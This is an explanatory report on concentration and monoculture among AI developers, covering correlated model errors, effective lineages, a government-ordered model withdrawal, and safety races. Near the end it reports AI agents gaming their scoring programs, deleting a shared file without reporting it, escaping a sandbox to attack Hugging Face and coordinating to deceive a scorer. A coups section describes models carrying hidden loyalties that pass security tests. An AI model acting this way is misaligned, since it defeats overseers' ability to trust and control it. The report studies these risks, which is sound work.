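Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy more carefully. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on most questions even if they have nothing in common. Their measure is therefore

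similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. It also takes account of how confident each model was in each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models, the more alike their mistakes.

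Chen's tests cover more recent models. Among 15 models from nine providers, the average correlation between failures was 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Chen then gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent, compared with the 2.3 per cent expected from the correlations between pairs of models. The true rate could be somewhat lower, because 17 is a small number and an error in the answer key would cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

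Multiple-choice tests aren't the only place where this happens:

- **Programming.** *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Majority voting brought less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and no combination beat the best single model.
- **Rough numerical estimates.** In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of 15 small models had a correlation of about 0.65. Faulty answer keys explained little of it.
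- **Knowledge of writing systems.** *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) put 3,000 yes-or-no items about 300 scripts to four models. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of them.
- **Forecasting.** Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research.

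The forecasting figure probably overstates the problem. Spiro defines a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome, 0 or 1, is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "40 per cent" to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception.

### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

A similar objection applies to most of these studies. Two unrelated students will both pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones, so their results will be correlated. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), two of whom had worked on the research described above, added question difficulty to the baseline in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They assumed that a language model's chance of getting a question right depends on its ability and the question's difficulty, and counted any remaining agreement as evidence of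 monoculture. Across 72 models, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative.

That doesn't settle the matter, because Jo and colleagues have to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model shares the same weakness, the method counts the affected questions as hard and doesn't detect the weakness. They showed this by analysing OpenAI's models alone, which made the models appear independent of one another. The correlation emerged once they added other developers' models. In a larger collection of 451 mostly open-weight models, two clusters remained that matched the models' origins better than their strengths in particular subjects.

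The clinic needs to know only how often both models are wrong, but the reason they fail is crucial for anyone deciding whether to pay for new model makers. If a question is hard for any model, a newcomer's model will probably fail on it too. If existing models fail because the same facts are missing from their data, a newcomer with different data could succeed.

### Do models write alike?

Many requests have no right answer, and different models can still answer them similarly. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended prompts to 25 models and collected 50 answers to each prompt from each model. They converted each answer to a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the words "with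 bold, eye-catching" to describe a line of phone cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think these scores exaggerate the effect. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated prompts as a reference point, and those score only about 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs scored about 0.7, mainly because both answers were short English replies to the same request. The original pairs still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so some excess similarity remained.

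Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, and nobody knows whether they would be more original than the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with human writers but dropped it because they suspected most of the submissions came from AI.

They also found that telling a model in the prompt that it was a poet known for startling imagery made the answers considerably more varied and the most common idea less dominant, though the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. Similarity can be superficial in programming, too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) finds that AI assistants have made people's coding style more uniform, while their approaches to problems remain diverse.

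### Why separate companies build similar models

Having different developers makes little difference to the correlation between models. In Chen's easier tests, the correlation was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. In the harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. The study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between same-family and different-family pairs.

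Kim and colleagues tried to separate the influences statistically. In the larger collection, sharing a developer raised the rate of identical mistakes by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. In the smaller one, which includes more of the well-known commercial models, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. In that collection, two models that were both one standard deviation above average in accuracy shared about 13.5 points more of their mistakes than two average models did. If that pattern holds, models from competing companies will become more alike as they improve.

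Shared data is the most obvious cause. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) notes that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Olmo, from four organisations, all draw on Common Crawl, GitHub, books and Wikipedia. Models may also learn the errors of the people who wrote that text. Spiro found that human forecasters before ChatGPT misjudged much the same subjects as the models later did, although the comparison covers only five subject areas.

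Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training contributes to it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies fine-tune or distil from common base models and test their models on the same benchmarks. A developer that uses the same tests as its rivals will tend to fix and overlook the same weaknesses.

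The effect of architecture is less clear. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States* (2026) compared how four models represent concepts internally. Three had the usual design, which reads text from left to right, and by one measure they resembled each other more than they resembled the fourth, regardless of developer or data. But *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that models with random, untrained parameters scored 0.86 on the same measure, while trained ones scored 0.61. Much of this similarity therefore exists before training, so it is weak evidence that models make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues did examine mistakes, and their preliminary analysis suggests that switching to Mamba, an unusual architecture, may not be enough to make models differ.

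Chance creates some variety among models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) studied models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their predictions grew more alike for common words such as "the", but for other words they sometimes ended up further apart than at the start.

### A hundred makers can mean two lineages

Most new makers start from someone else's base model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that related models tend to share traits. Adaptation didn't generally make the collection more varied in language, since multilingual models tended to have English-only descendants. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) studied 143 descendants of a single 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that knowing a model's ancestry helps predict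 its performance.

Suppose a country has 100 makers, of whom 60 use one base model, 25 a second, 10 a third and 5 a fourth. The effective number of lineages is

1 ÷ (0.60² + 0.25² + 0.10² + 0.05²) = 1 ÷ 0.435 ≈ 2.3.

The makers are as concentrated as if they were spread evenly over 2.3 base models. The sum in brackets is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index again, with the shares written as fractions. (Schaeffer and colleagues count metaphors with a formula that gives more weight to rare categories, and it would give 2.8 here.) Doing this for real models requires tracing each one to its base, a problem Longpre and colleagues faced when they divided up credit for downloads.

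| Change | Makers | Effective lineages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2.3 |
| 900 more makers join in the same proportions | 1,000 | 2.3 |
| 100 more makers join, all using the most popular base | 200 | 1.5 |
| Five more makers pretrain their own models, which nobody else adapts | 105 | 2.5 |
| 50 makers leave the most popular base for five new ones, ten on each | 100 | 7.4 |

New base models therefore add little diversity to the field until other people build on them. Five groups could each spend millions of dollars on pretraining and together raise the number only from 2.3 to 2.5.

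Even these figures are too optimistic, because they treat separate lineages as unrelated. Suppose that models with the same base fail on exactly the same questions, and that models with different bases have a correlation of 0.4, close to what Chen measured. The average correlation between two of the original 100 makers' models is then

0.435 + 0.565 × 0.4 = 0.66,

so all 100 are worth about 1.5 independent models. In the last row of the table, the same calculation gives 2.1. However many lineages there are, the result can't exceed 2.5 while the correlation between them stays at 0.4. Getting past that would take base models that are less alike than today's.

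### Which new models would add something?

Today's models get different questions right. On Chen's harder test, the best single model got 85 per cent of the questions right, but at least one of the 15 models was right on 97 per cent. So for four out of five questions that the best model missed, another model had the right answer. But it is hard to tell which model is right. On the easier tests, Chen tried four automatic methods of choosing which model to use, and none captured more than 9 per cent of the possible gain.

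Choosing a varied group in advance works a little better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how differently 38 models produce text by compressing their answers together. The combined file shrinks more if two answers share a lot of structure. Groups of five models chosen to be as different as possible by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than groups whose members were equally accurate. The gain is useful but modest, given that these were the most varied groups out of half a million possible combinations.

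Models from the few largest companies also differ somewhat. In Spiro's forecasting test, Gemini overestimated the chance of events by 14 percentage points on average and Claude by 7. Buyers can get that kind of difference without new makers.

Lightly adapting a popular base model and distilling a leading model probably add the least diversity of the projects open to small groups. Pretraining from scratch on the usual web text should add somewhat more, but rival companies already do that with far more money, and their models still tend to make the same mistakes. Small teams also have good reason to copy proven designs, as the Marin team did for its one chance at a large training run.

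New training data looks like the most promising way to make models differ. A hospital network, a weapons laboratory or a community with a rarely written language can train on records that no large company has. Apertus, which was trained on a thousand languages, is an attempt at this. There is little direct evidence that such data makes models differ, though, because the large similarity studies mostly used English questions on general subjects, which would miss what such a model does differently. The shared errors about writing systems at least suggest that the leading models have gaps that new data could fill.

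A small group's model will usually also be less accurate, which limits the value of its difference. Suppose the clinic's main model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the clinic can choose between two models to check it. One is equally accurate, but its errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the main model's. The other comes from a small group and is wrong 20 per cent of the time, but its errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with the main model's. The main model and the checker are both wrong on 6.4 per cent of questions with the first checker and 4.4 per cent with the second, so the small group's model catches more of the main model's mistakes. But it also wrongly disputes 15.6 per cent of all answers, compared with 3.6 per cent for the more accurate checker, and a doctor has to look into each of those. If the correlation between its errors and the main model's rose above about 0.37,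 it would also catch fewer mistakes than the more accurate checker.

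## What goes wrong when a few developers dominate?

Critics of concentration worry that access to models depends on decisions by a few companies and their governments. A clinic that uses one model to check another, for example, needs both models to remain available. Critics also doubt that outsiders can properly check the companies' work, object that so few people decide what models will say, and fear that someone could use the most capable models to seize power. New model makers would help with some of these problems much more than with others.

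### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. The order gave no details of the security concern behind it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

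Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says that weaker models, including its competitors', could do everything the researchers got Fable to do. Anthropic trained an extra filter, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also confirmed the change.

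British hospitals, companies and researchers suddenly lost access to Fable, according to a member of parliament quoted in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that when other people control infrastructure, they can unplug it. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the arrival of the "kill switch". It also notes that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after a US executive order, and that a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services when the United States sanctioned him.

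The practical damage in June was probably limited. Fable had been out for only three days, so few organisations can have relied on it yet, and all of Anthropic's other models kept working. Even in August, Fable brought in only 11 per cent of Anthropic's revenue from business customers, far less than the older and cheaper Opus 4.8, according to figures from 70,000 businesses reported by Gizmodo.

Customers could also switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or to an open-weight model. Kilo, a company that sells access to many models, recommended two Chinese ones in its blog post *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos*. They were MiniMax M3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code, which came out the same week. Several hosting companies already offered M3, and users could run it themselves. Switching would have been much harder if the government had blocked all of Anthropic's models after customers had spent a year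 building on them.

A second American developer might not have been a safe backup. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that after what happened to Anthropic, such requests are voluntary in name only. The government's framework for reviewing new models was still secret in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it was unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

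People who favour concentration can draw the opposite lesson. The government could withdraw Fable because one company held every copy. If the danger had been real and Anthropic had published the weights, no order could have recalled them. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight. It objects that this decision was arbitrary, followed no formal testing process and came after customers had started using the model. Anthropic also wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Published criteria, notice and a right of appeal would make such cut-offs less arbitrary, even if no new developers entered the field.

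### The same chips and clouds

Marciniak points out that models from different companies may depend on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or distribution platform (*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, 2026). A user who wants a backup in case of a cut-off therefore has to check what the backup depends on besides its developer. The table shows how three kinds of backup would probably fare for a hospital outside the United States.

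| US government action | Another American closed model | Open-weight model on an American cloud | Open-weight model on the hospital's own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders one company to withdraw a model | Works | Works | Works |
| Restricts all leading closed American models | Fails | Works | Works |
| Stops American clouds from serving foreigners | Probably fails | Fails | Works |
| Stops exports of AI chips | Works | Works | Works until the chips fail or demand grows |

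New model makers help most with the problems in the first two rows. They do little about the other two if they rent from the same three cloud companies and buy from NVIDIA, as most do. Moving the computers to another country may not help either. The French Council warns that hosting data and computing in France wouldn't stop the United States from cutting off American services that run there.

A shared cloud limits how much protection extra suppliers give. Suppose each model company has a 5 per cent chance of a long interruption in a given year, and the cloud they all use has a 2 per cent chance. A hospital with one supplier has a 6.9 per cent chance of losing service. A second supplier cuts that to 2.2 per cent, but even with ten suppliers the chance is still 2 per cent, because they all fail when the cloud does.

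European governments would like to control more of the hardware. Nolan cites estimates that the EU gets 70 per cent of its cloud computing from outside, and that the United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A law proposed in June aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, but it would require only about a tenth of cloud contracts to meet a strong standard of European control. The Decoder found European researchers divided between those who want massive joint investment and those who think Europe can't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

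Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should focus on smaller, more efficient models instead of racing to match the American ones. A small model might not replace the best ones on long tasks, but a backup only has to keep the hospital running until the main service returns. A model a year or two behind the frontier may be good enough for that, and small groups can already train one.

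### Who can check the work?

Concentration can also make it harder for outsiders to find a model's flaws. Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that pre-release tests don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that developers keep much of the relevant information to themselves. Marciniak adds that universities without industrial-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims.

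In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish taking part in a test from controlling it. They define an independent evaluator as one that can choose its methods and publish its findings without undue influence from the developer or the computing provider, repeat its tests, and keep working over time. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and the roles of ten national institutes in three international tests. Evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, data, funding or model access were at most partly independent.

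In one of the international tests, held in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models. In each exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models. Most of the other members were wealthy countries too, so African institutions' lack of money can't be the only reason for the division of labour. The study relies on published documents, and some institutes may have done work that nobody recorded.

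Some tests of a model's behaviour are cheap. Running 10,000 tasks of 20,000 tokens each costs $2,000 at $10 per million tokens. But the result shows only what the model did. To find out whether a particular training decision caused the behaviour, a researcher may need to retrain the model without that decision, which would cost more than $1 billion for the frontier-scale run priced earlier.

Outsiders may not be able to repeat even the cheap test. A university team halfway through a study of Fable on 12 June had to stop for 19 days. When the model came back, its new filter blocked more harmless coding requests, so repeating the tests in July would have measured a different system. The developer can also cut off individual researchers. Adan and colleagues cite an earlier argument that people who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might end their access.

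But large companies can pay for testing that small ones can't. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. The American and British governments, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards. Anthropic has since promised government testers earlier access to some models, help from its staff and significant computing power. A developer the size of Marin, which has ten full-time staff, could hardly match that.

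This is probably better testing than most small developers could arrange, but Anthropic still sets the terms for much of it. The company publishes the main account of the results, and it can change a voluntary promise later. Governments could require such access by law and pay for evaluators' computing, which would improve scrutiny even if the number of developers stayed the same.

New developers improve scrutiny when they publish their data and intermediate models, as the Olmo and Marin teams do. Researchers can then test how a change in training affects a model's behaviour, though these models are well behind the best commercial ones. More closed developers would mostly add models for the same few evaluators to check.

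### Who decides what a model refuses?

When a developer releases a model, it decides what the model will help with. Marciniak calls this private governance, because a company's terms can determine what research people may do, how long the company keeps their data and when it suspends an account. Marciniak doesn't consider concentration a rights violation in itself, but thinks the risk of one is greatest when people need the service, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how it makes decisions and have nowhere to appeal.

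Setting Fable's cybersecurity filter took a lot of judgement. Anthropic chose to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It knew this would frustrate users but accepted that so it could release the model widely.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day about computer security, of which 1,000 come from attackers. A filter that stops 99 per cent of the attackers' requests and 5 per cent of everyone else's will block 990 malicious requests and about 50,000 honest ones. Engineers can measure those rates, but deciding whether stopping one malicious request is worth blocking about 50 honest ones takes a value judgement, and a hospital's security team and a national intelligence agency might reasonably disagree about it. When most people use models from a few companies, those companies make that judgement for them.

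A government can influence these choices too, and a few companies are easier to pressure than hundreds. The Center for American Progress article mentions the Trump administration's order against "woke AI" and suggests that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers before letting a company release it. It gives no evidence that this has happened, and the center is a political opponent of the administration. But if the approval rules are secret, the public has little chance of finding out. Switching to a Chinese model may replace one government's influence with another's, since Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude to produce inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions.

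Journalists and lawmakers are more likely to notice a bad rule in a large company's widely used filter than in one of a thousand little-used models. But public criticism doesn't let users decide the rules, and a company may ignore it if its users can't easily leave.

New makers can probably reduce this harm more cheaply than the others. A group that dislikes an open-weight model's tone or refusals can change them with a small adapter. For example, a medical charity could let its model discuss drug doses frankly, and a school could make the same model more cautious. But some makers would remove safeguards that protect other people, and a wider choice of values includes some that most people reject.

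### How a small group might seize power

In the 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take control of a country. Coups have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and they fail if enough of these people refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could do their jobs, so the plotters would no longer need their cooperation.

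Davidson and colleagues describe three ways one person or a small group might use AI to seize power. A head of state or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. The head of an AI company could secretly make its models loyal to them, and those models might pass every security test and then act together once the army had installed them. If the models also do the research for the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI with abilities far beyond anyone else's, such as designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers, and use it to gain power gradually until nobody could stop them.

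The argument depends on AI outperforming the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power. The first two routes also require armies and governments to hand important work to AI before anyone can reliably check whom it obeys. The third requires one group to get well ahead and stay there long enough to use its lead. This is less likely if capabilities spread quickly, because rivals with similar systems can defend themselves and warn others.

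Exclusive access already exists in a milder form. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and it first released the model to only a few partners. The Center for American Progress article describes a hypothetical president who gives one political party's national committee early access to new models before an election and denies it to the other. That would be far short of a coup, but it shows how control over access could become political power. The article recommends that Congress require the government to disclose such decisions and let courts review them.

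Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to set rules against misuse, audit models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several groups that can watch one another. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, but they don't propose hundreds of model makers as the solution.

An army could make it much less likely that most of its AI systems are compromised by buying from a few suppliers instead of one. Suppose it buys all its AI from one company, and there is a 5 per cent chance that someone has hidden a loyalty in the model. If it instead buys a quarter from each of four companies with the same independent risk, the chance that at least three quarters of its systems are compromised falls to about 0.05 per cent. The chance that at least one supplier is compromised rises to about 19 per cent, so the army has to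 be able to withstand losing a quarter of its systems or having them turn against it. With 100 suppliers, it would almost certainly have at least one compromised model.

If the four companies adapted the same base model and the loyalty was already in it, the army would again face a 5 per cent chance that everything is compromised. It needs suppliers with separately developed base models, and preferably separate owners and staff, more than it needs many suppliers.

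Those who favour concentration argue that a few developers can also agree on precautions more easily. After the June order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious a breach of a model's safeguards is. Their draft has four criteria: how much an attacker would gain, how many kinds of attack the breach would help with, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. Hundreds of developers would probably take longer to agree on such a standard, and some would ignore it.

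The French Council describes the claim that only a few companies can safely hold the most advanced AI as a familiar strategy that large technology companies use to justify more control and stifle competition. The claim could be true even though the companies benefit from it, but their interest in it is a good reason to have someone else judge which models are too dangerous to share, and to make sure those judges can't keep the models for themselves.

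## What safety risks come with many developers?

An army that buys AI from several independent suppliers is safer from a plot inside any one of them, but more suppliers also means more chances for a dangerous mistake. People who favour concentration expect developers in a crowded field to cut corners to keep up, and worry that the least cautious developer will make decisions that affect everyone. Some of these risks grow with the number of developers. Others depend on how close the leaders are to each other, or on whether developers publish their weights. The world already faces those risks with only a few frontier developers.

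### Racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how competition could affect safety. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

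A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is 2, the largest possible difference in skill is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *se* to it. But its AI also becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. Cutting corners stops paying when these are equal:

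se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en),

with *s* limited to 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

A team gains as much from skimping on safety against nine rivals as against one. The expected harm to itself is smaller against nine, because a team suffers from its own recklessness only if it wins, and it wins less often with more rivals. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases where each team knows its own capability and where every team knows everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and *e* is 1.

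| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Reducing enmity greatly reduces the risk, and if *e* falls to 0.5, the figures for five teams drop to 20, 44 and 45 per cent. Adding teams can occasionally make the race safer, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five, but 17 per cent for ten.

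The bad results for large numbers of teams depend on treating every newcomer as an equal competitor. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the team in second place. If Δ is 0.6 and *e* is 1, the leader chooses 0.6, and adding a hundred teams further back doesn't change that. Frontier developers are probably closest to this case because they can test each other's products. A university whose model is more than a year behind the frontier therefore adds little pressure to reduce safety, but another company just behind the leader could add a lot.

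The race model also makes two assumptions that aren't quite true of AI companies. It assumes a single race with a single prize, but the lead has changed hands several times. It also assumes that precautions never help a team win, but some customers will pay extra for a reliable model.

A few firms are enough for a race. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promises to pause regardless of what its competitors did. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, cited this decision in November when it organised a statement calling the company unsafe.

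The race model suggests why such promises are hard to keep. Each of the five teams in the first column of the table chooses a safety level of 0.4. If one team alone raised its level to 1, its chance of winning would fall from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent, while the chance of disaster would fall only from 60 to 58 per cent. If all five did so, there would be no risk of disaster and each would still have a 20 per cent chance of winning. Unlike the teams in the model, a real company that pauses might also persuade others to follow or lead governments to act, and Anthropic may have had reasons for its decision besides competition. Still, the calculation favours joint commitments, which five companies can negotiate more easily than fifty.

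### One optimist is enough

A developer in tenth place can do harm if its model is capable enough, although the race model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why such harm becomes more likely as the number of decision-makers grows, even if all of them mean well.

They consider an action that any one of *N* people could take and that would affect everybody, such as publishing the weights of a powerful model. Each person estimates the value of the action to society, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is actually harmful, it will still happen as long as one person is optimistic enough. When each person has a probability *p* of making this mistake,

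P(at least one acts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, reportedly expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The table applies the formula to developers who each have a 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a harmful release is safe.

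| Developers | Separate decisions that could cause the harm | Chance of at least one harmful release |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.9% |
| 50 | 50 | 39.5% |
| 500 | 500 | 99.3% |
| 500, in five groups that each rely on one shared safety test | 5 | 4.9% |
| 500, of which ten have a model capable of the harm | 10 | 9.6% |
| 5, each releasing ten models | 50 | 39.5% |

The fourth row shows the effect of correlation. If 100 developers rely on the same test and the test is wrong, all 100 make the same mistake. The expected number of harmful releases is five in both the third and fourth rows, but in the fourth there are usually none and occasionally 100. Correlated judgement is therefore safer when a single release is enough to do lasting damage. It can be worse when society could cope with one harmful release but not with 100 at once.

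This means diversity can both help and harm. A clinic that checks one model against another wants their errors to be independent, because it can compare the answers before it acts. But independent developers can release models without first comparing their judgments. Bostrom and colleagues point out that as a group grows, the average of its independent estimates gets more accurate, but the highest estimate gets further above the truth, and the person with the highest estimate is the one who acts.

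In the fifth row, only ten of the 500 developers have models capable enough to cause the harm, so the rest can't cause it however poor their judgement. That number can rise quickly. As training gets cheaper, more developers can reach the required capability by themselves, and if one of the ten publishes its weights, the other 490 can reach it within days.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should be more reluctant to do so. In one of their examples, four people who can't communicate get the best results if each acts only when their estimate of the benefit exceeds zero by at least one standard deviation of the estimate's error. People who can communicate could share their evidence, hold a majority vote or defer to an existing institution. Under this principle, a developer that wants to publish a model should ask why others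 with similar models haven't.

One objection is that much progress came from people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the successes of such people better than the failures, and that a vote could include outsiders, who might have supported Ellsberg. They also accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, when scholars were too deferential for other reasons. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, goes further and claims that acting alone is normally beneficial.

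Giving every developer a veto creates the reverse problem. If 50 developers all had to approve a useful release and each had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, they would block it 39.5 per cent of the time. A majority vote avoids both errors. But a group can reverse a mistaken delay and can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, which is a reason to lean towards caution for the most capable models.

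### How safeguards differ between developers

If small developers were much less careful than large ones, a field with more developers would be more dangerous for that reason alone. The best recent comparison doesn't show such a neat split between small and large developers. The security company Gray Swan tests AI agents on ordinary tasks and counts how often they cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covered 20 models on this test in December 2026. In one case, reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

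| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

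Google's models alone have rates from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, which is most of the range. The two worst models are closed ones from very rich companies. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the open-weight models did poorly as a group, but that they came from NVIDIA, Z.ai and Moonshot. None of those is a small group like Marin. Money isn't enough to make a model behave well. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 per cent for Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent for Opus 5.5, so a developer's attention to the problem may matter more. The exact ranking is uncertain, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

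The leading developers' models also do worse on harder tests. The UK's AI Security Institute used another AI model to search records of its cybersecurity tests for rule-breaking. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models the institute tested cheated, and when asked afterwards they called it wrong less than half the time. In July, OpenAI was running its own agents in another cybersecurity test when they escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the scoring program.

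Gray Swan also measures how often someone can talk a model into helping with chemical or biological weapons. In the biological test, a single attempt succeeded 2.9 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made twenty would have a 44 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 72 per cent chance against Neon. Even the better safeguard only slows a persistent attacker, unless the company notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

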